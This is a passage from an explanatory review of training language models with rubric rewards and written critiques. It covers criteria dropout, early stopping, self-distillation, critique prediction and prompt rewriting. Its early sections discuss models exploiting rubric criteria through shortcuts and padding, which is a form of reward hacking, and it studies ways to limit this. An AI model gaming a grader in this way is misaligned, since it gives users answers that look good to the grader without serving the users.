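| Sum of points | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
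| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score guided by the rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers and changing the weights barely helped, while every method that stopped adding up individual criteria recovered at least about a third of the loss. Using one overall score worked as well as ProRubric. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a rubric works better as guidance for a single score. But no version scored close to the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. A model trained only to imitate example answers from the same dataset scored 66.3 on those criteria, although its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 41.1 to 36.0 percent.

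### Dropping criteria or stopping early

Yang, Guo and colleagues instead remove a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

Removing about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training, as graded by the stronger judge, from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science questions. Smaller models also improved in most settings. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

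Near-duplicate criteria make random removal less effective. If two criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50 percent chance of removal, both disappear only 25 percent of the time. Removing them as a pair raises this to 50 percent, and this change improved the results further.

Random removal slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The model trained without it peaked at 67.5 percent on science questions, well above the 57.4 percent that the model trained with it averaged late in training. Stopping ordinary training at the peak would have worked better, but finding the peak required a judge that costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

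Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal for when to stop training. They have the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop without a panel.

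### Combining rubrics with preferences

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* accounts for the difficulty of each criterion. Models trained this way gave answers 10.6 to 47.9 percent shorter than those from ordinary rubric training. The shorter answers may contain less padding, but the lower length limit in the ProRubric experiment shows that shorter answers aren't necessarily better.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some qualities decline as the total rubric score rises. One of its remedies compares responses separately on each quality, so a quality with many criteria can't dominate. Another uses overall preferences to find qualities that the rubric leaves out. In chat, science and medicine, this second method generally produced better responses than training on a single reward or adding several rewards together.

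## Do models learn more from written feedback than from scores?

Training with written critiques has produced much better models than training with rewards alone on logic puzzles, but only slightly better ones in mathematics. In the experiment with the largest gains, the model that wrote the critiques was almost 30 times the size of the one being trained, which may therefore have learned solutions from the critiques as well as what its mistakes were.

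The argument for critiques is that they can explain what is wrong with a response, information that a reward leaves out. Suppose pasta response A gets a below-average rubric score. GRPO then makes the whole response less likely, including its correct statement that air pressure is lower on a mountain. Training can still correct the error, because responses that get the boiling point right will keep scoring higher, but this may take thousands of attempts and works only if some of them succeed. A critique such as "lower pressure lowers the boiling point" supplies the correction after one attempt, even if every attempt fails.

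However, a critique doesn't change a model until a training method turns it into an update. For that update to help, the critique must be accurate, and the updated model must perform better without being given one.

### Training on revised answers

An early method was to have a model revise its answer and then train it on the revision. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, a person described the most important shortcoming of a summary by a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The model wrote five revisions and judged which one best followed the feedback. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the chosen revisions.

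Human evaluators compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The reward model in the last row learned from pairwise preferences, and it also did well without the revisions. When it chose the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned model, the result beat every fine-tuned model that wrote a single summary. So the experiment suggests that written feedback and preferences complement each other, but it doesn't show that written feedback is better.

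Evaluators preferred the revised summary to the original 63.9 percent of the time when the model revised with feedback, and 59.4 percent in a control where it revised without feedback. About two thirds of the improvement over an even split therefore came from revision alone. Feedback had a clearer effect on what the model fixed. Revisions addressed the most important fault 49.6 percent of the time with feedback and 30.8 percent without it.

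Only the largest models could use feedback. On a simple test of removing specified words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter models succeeded 36 to 39 percent of the time, while smaller models succeeded at most about 8 percent of the time.

### Moving a correction into the first attempt

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combined critiques with rewards. Their learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and their critic, the judge that wrote the critiques, was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training has two turns:

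1. The learner answers a prompt x₀ with a first attempt y₀.
2. The critic reads both and writes a critique c₀ of fewer than 200 words.
3. The learner reads the prompt, its attempt and the critique, which together form a new prompt x₁, and writes a revised answer y₁.
4. Both answers get a reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

The first attempt matters most because users want a good answer at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both the first attempt and the revision mostly teaches the learner to use critiques. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about which of five people always tell the truth, 63.6 percent of revised answers were correct after this training, but only 35.2 percent of first attempts were.

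Self-distillation deals with this by making the revised answer more likely as a reply to the original prompt. The update is

average over i of Aᵢ · ∇ log π(y₁ᵢ | x₀)

where π is the learner, ∇ log π(y₁ᵢ | x₀) is the direction that makes revised answer i more probable, and Aᵢ is that answer's advantage. The critique doesn't appear in the formula. The learner practises giving straight away an answer that it had reached only after criticism.

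Strictly, the update should weight each revised answer by π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁), because the learner had the critique when it wrote the answer. But small differences at each token multiply over a long answer. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the logarithm of this ratio averaged 142, which corresponds to a factor of more than 10⁶¹. Song and colleagues left the weighting out, which biased the update, but training was more stable and reached better results.

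### How a baseline can erase the signal

For revised answers, the obvious GRPO baseline is the mean reward of the revised answers themselves. If each of N answers succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them get the same reward is

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

Song and colleagues used groups of eight.

| Success rate of revised answers | Chance that all eight rewards are equal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
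| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

A tied group teaches the learner nothing, and the better the critiques work, the more often ties occur.

Song and colleagues therefore subtract the mean reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts and all eight revised answers are right, the baseline is 0.25, and each revised answer gets an advantage of 0.75 instead of zero. The signal disappears only when the first attempts are already right. On Knights and Knaves and in mathematics, this baseline improved first attempts more than the usual one did. It also worked better than imitating only the correct revisions, a method close to Scheurer and colleagues'.

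### Learning to predict the critique

Song and colleagues' other method trains the learner to write the critic's comment on its own attempt. The extra loss is

loss = −log π(c₀ | x₀, y₀)

and ordinary reinforcement learning on both turns continues alongside it. This loss never shows the learner a corrected answer, so it isn't obvious why it should improve first attempts.

One reason is that failed attempts still get critiques, so the learner has feedback to learn from even when successes are rare. On Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid of zeros and ones, the untrained learner was right about once in a thousand attempts. A training batch contained 256 first attempts, so at that rate about 77 percent of batches would have no success. Song and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of early training, that predicting critiques changes parts of the learner's internal representation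 that rare rewards barely affect. The proof doesn't show that those changes improve the answers.

A learner trained this way can also criticise its own work when no critic is available. Its answers improved when it revised them for up to five rounds, although the gains levelled off after the first few.

### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

The table shows the quality of first attempts, made without any critique. "Two turns" means ordinary reinforcement learning in which the second turn's prompt includes critiques. The name in brackets is the set of training problems.

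| Test | Untrained | Rewards only | Two turns | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
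| AIME24 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench stories (1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (1 to 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

In the Shortest Path task, a model must find a route through a grid with obstacles, or answer "infeasible" if there is none. Song and colleagues observed that the model trained only on rewards got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid, so its 38.5 percent probably reflects the share of grids without a route. A critique can help a stuck model by pointing to a legal move it overlooked, even when all eight attempts give the same wrong answer.

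Binary Matrix is an exception to the claim that two-turn training barely helps first attempts. Two-turn training reached 95 percent there, which left little room for the new methods to improve on it.

The new methods beat training with rewards alone by 2 to 8 percentage points on MATH500, and by 43 and 51 points on Knights and Knaves. On AIME24, a rise from 5.8 to 8.8 percent means about one more problem solved per run, because the test has only 30 problems. Song and colleagues attribute the larger gains on Knights and Knaves to the closer resemblance between its training and test problems. The same program generated both sets of puzzles, while the mathematics problems for training and testing came from different collections.

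The methods compared don't use the same amount of computation. Training with critiques can require generating twice as many answers per prompt, plus a critique from a very large model for each first attempt.

### Did the critiques pass on solutions?

To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence telling the learner whether its previous answer was correct. They kept the rest of the method, including the second attempt and self-distillation. The learner did worse than with full critiques on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so getting a second attempt and being told whether the first answer was correct can't explain the method's whole gain.

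But a full critique can both identify a mistake and contain the solution, and this control removes both. The critic was told to give "concrete, actionable hints" but wasn't forbidden to give the answer. Two of the critiques that Song and colleagues publish give it away. In a Shortest Path example, the critic lists every square on a correct route. In a mathematics example, it corrects the learner's last addition and states the final answer, 56,841. A Knights and Knaves critique only points out circular reasoning and suggests how to look for contradictions.

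The scores on revised answers give some further evidence. On MATH500, one critique raised the untrained learner's score from 37.6 to 58.3 percent. We would expect such a gain if the critiques revealed a lot about the specific problem, which may also explain why so little carried over to other problems. On Knights and Knaves, the score rose only from 5.8 to 11.9 percent, and on Shortest Path it didn't rise. If those critiques contained solutions, the untrained learner mostly couldn't use them. After two-turn training, however, it solved 83.6 percent of Shortest Path grids with a critique and 38.4 percent without one, as we would expect if it had learned to copy the critic's route.

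Even if critiques gave away many answers, the learner's improvement would be real, because it solved new puzzles without help. What would change is the explanation. Training a small model on a large model's solutions is an old technique, and it might have worked as well as critiques. A better test would use the same critic for four kinds of message:

| | No solution | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| **No diagnosis** | "Your previous answer was incorrect." | the critic's own worked answer |
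| **Diagnosis** | names the faulty step and says why it is wrong | names the faulty step and gives the correct answer |

Song and colleagues tested the top-left message and an uncontrolled mixture of the two bottom-row messages. If just naming the faulty step worked nearly as well as their ordinary critiques, the learner would be benefiting from the judgment. If a worked answer with no diagnosis did as well, the critiques would seem to help more by passing on solutions.

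On Knights and Knaves puzzles, a program could write the diagnosis. For example, it could report that Elizabeth's statement is true under the learner's answer, even though that answer labels her a liar. Using an 8-billion-parameter critic would be a simpler check, but a poor result would be hard to interpret because a small critic may also judge badly.

### Learning without a stronger critic

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid the problem of a stronger critic by using the same model as learner and teacher. The model writes a program, and the test environment returns feedback such as "division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused the error. The model then reads this feedback and reassesses every token it wrote, as Hong and colleagues' judges did with human explanations.

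The advantage of a token is

log [ π(token | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(token | x, earlier tokens) ]

where x is the problem and f the feedback. In one example, a user asks for the numbers from 1 to n, the model writes a correct function, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The part of the code that makes the list include n then becomes less likely. If the probability of one such token fell from 0.9 to 0.3, its advantage would be log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect would stay close to zero.

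An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way reached 48.8 percent accuracy on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest questions, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO. This training matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs. The teacher could see two kinds of feedback: the environment's message and a correct program the learner had written in another attempt. The table shows their separate effects after 60 training steps.

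| What the teacher sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The environment's message | 39.9% |
| The learner's own correct program | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the attempt it is assessing | 44.5% |

Messages alone did no better than the 41.2 percent that GRPO reached after 80 steps. Adding them to the learner's own correct programs raised accuracy by 5.7 points, which is a better estimate of what written feedback can add without a stronger model. In the standard set-up, the teacher sees the message only when none of the attempts in a group succeeded, a case in which GRPO provides no learning signal.

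Self-distillation can also help without written feedback. On science questions and tool use, Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher only the learner's own correct answers. Final accuracy averaged about 70 percent, compared with 67 percent for GRPO. Some of its advantage over GRPO therefore comes from assigning credit token by token.

The most direct evidence that messages can guide a learner before its first success comes from an experiment on nine hard problems. For each problem, the untrained model had less than a 3 percent chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. The researchers trained the model on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, self-distillation found a solution in 53.2 percent of runs, compared with 41.5 percent for repeated sampling and 35.6 percent for a long conversation that included the feedback. The researchers kept only problems that at least one of the three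 methods had solved, so these rates don't apply to hard problems in general.

Weaker models gained less from self-distillation, which only slightly outperformed GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The method uses the model as its own teacher, so it works poorly when the model can't interpret an error message.

### Pooling the critiques of failed attempts

In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the learner all its failed attempts at a prompt and the critique of each, so it can combine a good idea from one attempt with the correction of another.

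If every response in a group fails, the method replaces one of them with a successful revision. In a group of eight, the mean reward rises from 0 to 0.125, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The learner also trains on writing revisions, which should improve its later revisions.

This study compares several feedback formats on the same 7,500 chat prompts. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model again served as the judge during training. The figures are averages of six scores on five chat and writing benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge.

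| Training signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Absolute score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Pairwise preference against a reference response | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Score guided by a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |
| Pairwise preference and separate critiques | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Pairwise preference and pooled critiques | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Adding separate critiques to pairwise preferences raised the average by 1 point for Llama and not at all for Qwen3. Critiques helped noticeably only when the learner saw several failures together and also trained on revising. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

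The large gain for Llama is doubtful. It depends partly on a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 69.7, while no other method scored above 43.3. According to the paper's text, the improvement over pairwise training on that benchmark was 12.7 percent, which doesn't match a rise from 43.2 to 69.7. Without this score, the lead over separate critiques falls from 9.3 to 5.9 points.

### Turning critiques into rewards for phrases

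A critique can also be turned into small rewards for parts of a response. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write critiques and mark the phrases that each one praised or criticised, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to do the same. When a model is trained on this feedback, every token in a praised phrase gets +1, every token in a criticised phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. In pasta response A, the tokens in "water boils at a higher temperature" would get −1, and those in the statement about air pressure would get +1.

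The table compares this with other ways of training Llama models of the same size. The code results are averages over four tests, and the summary results measure overlap with human-written summaries.

| Training | Code | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairwise preferences | 61.0% | 0.224 | 32.6% |
| PPO with one score per response | 62.5% | 0.262 | 32.4% |
| Imitating revisions | 62.3% | 0.259 | 30.1% |
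| Phrase rewards without written reasons | 59.2% | 0.275 | 28.6% |
| Phrase rewards with written reasons | 66.1% | 0.291 | 34.7% |

The last two rows differ in whether GPT-4o explained its judgment before marking phrases. Without that explanation, phrase rewards did worse than a single score on both code and AlpacaEval. The explanation seems to help by making the marks more accurate.

The learner never sees the critique and only receives numbers for the words it wrote, so the critique can't give it a solution. The 3.6-point gain over a single score on code is therefore better evidence that detailed judgment helps than Song and colleagues' larger gains, provided the single-score reward model learned from equally good labels.

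### Rewriting the prompt instead of the model

Written feedback can also improve a system without changing the model's weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite a system's prompts. The method runs the system on a few tasks and gives the language model the system's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors or failed rubric items. The language model then proposes a new prompt, which the method keeps if it raises the score on those tasks. To avoid settling too early on one approach, the method builds on any prompt that is best on at least one task, even if another prompt has a higher average score.

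One system searched for documents twice to answer a question. Its original prompt for the second search was a single sentence. The rewritten prompt told the system to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the system should search for the region.

Across six tasks, this method outperformed GRPO by 6 percent on average while using up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO's 24,000. A prompt can state in one sentence a useful rule that a model trained with GRPO has to learn from many rewards.

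*Feedback Descent* (2025) combines written explanations with pairwise preferences. An evaluator compares a new version of a text with the best one so far, says which is better and explains how to improve it. The preference decides which version to keep, and the explanations guide the next edit. The text can be, for example, a prompt or code that draws a unicorn.

Song and colleagues reimplemented this method to optimise prompts for their learner. It had almost no effect on the puzzles. The learner scored 5.5 percent on Knights and Knaves, compared with 5.8 percent for the untrained model. But on LitBench stories it scored 8.25, well above the 6.83 from training on rewards. Advice about good stories fits easily into a prompt, while an 8-billion-parameter model that can't solve a logic puzzle may not be able to follow written advice about it. The reimplementation ran for only five rounds, so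 its poor puzzle results may understate what the method can do.

### What happens when critiques are wrong?

None of these experiments corrupted a known share of the critiques to measure how much worse the models learned. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to need filtering because it can be noisy or subjective. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may fail to learn from misleading feedback.

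*Text2Grad* comes closest to testing this. In one version, the labels covered about 70 percent of the tokens, mostly function words such as "the", instead of selected phrases. The summary score fell from 0.291 to 0.196, about the same as before reinforcement learning and below the 0.262 from training with a single score per response. Detailed feedback can therefore be worse than a plain score if much of it is noise.

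Wang and colleagues argue that marking a good phrase as bad does more harm than missing a bad one, because the wrong mark pushes the model in the wrong direction. Of the tokens their own reward model marked as bad on general questions, GPT-4o marked only 46 percent as bad. Training with the reward model still improved the results, perhaps because GPT-4o had left many of the other tokens unmarked rather than marking them as good.

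The algorithms themselves suggest how much damage a false critique could do:

| Method | What limits the effect of a false critique |
|---|---|
| Imitating revisions | nothing, since the model picks the revision that best follows the feedback |
| Self-distillation with rewards | the reward for the revised answer |
| Predicting critiques | nothing, since the model learns to repeat the critique |
| Self-distillation without rewards | only the model's own doubts about the feedback |
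| Pooled critiques | the method inserts only successful revisions |
| Phrase rewards | nothing |
| Rewriting prompts with task scores | a new prompt must raise the score |
| Rewriting text with comparisons | a new version must win a comparison, often with the same evaluator |

Suppose a critique contains the false claim that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain, and the learner changes a correct answer to match. If the reward comes from a reliable answer key, the revised answer gets 0. With a baseline of 0.25, its advantage is −0.25, so self-distillation makes the mistake less likely. If the reward comes from an LLM judge that makes the same error, training reinforces the mistake.

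Even a reliable answer key checks only the final answer. In Song and colleagues' Knights and Knaves example, the revised answer assigns all five roles correctly, but its 14 steps never derive them. Five people have 32 possible role assignments, so a guess will occasionally be right. When it is, self-distillation trains the model to repeat both the answer and the reasoning that failed to derive it.

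The largest gains so far come from puzzles whose answers a program can check, where a false critique does the least harm. Programs can't check responses to open-ended requests in this way, and judges often give flawed reasons on such requests even when their verdicts are right.
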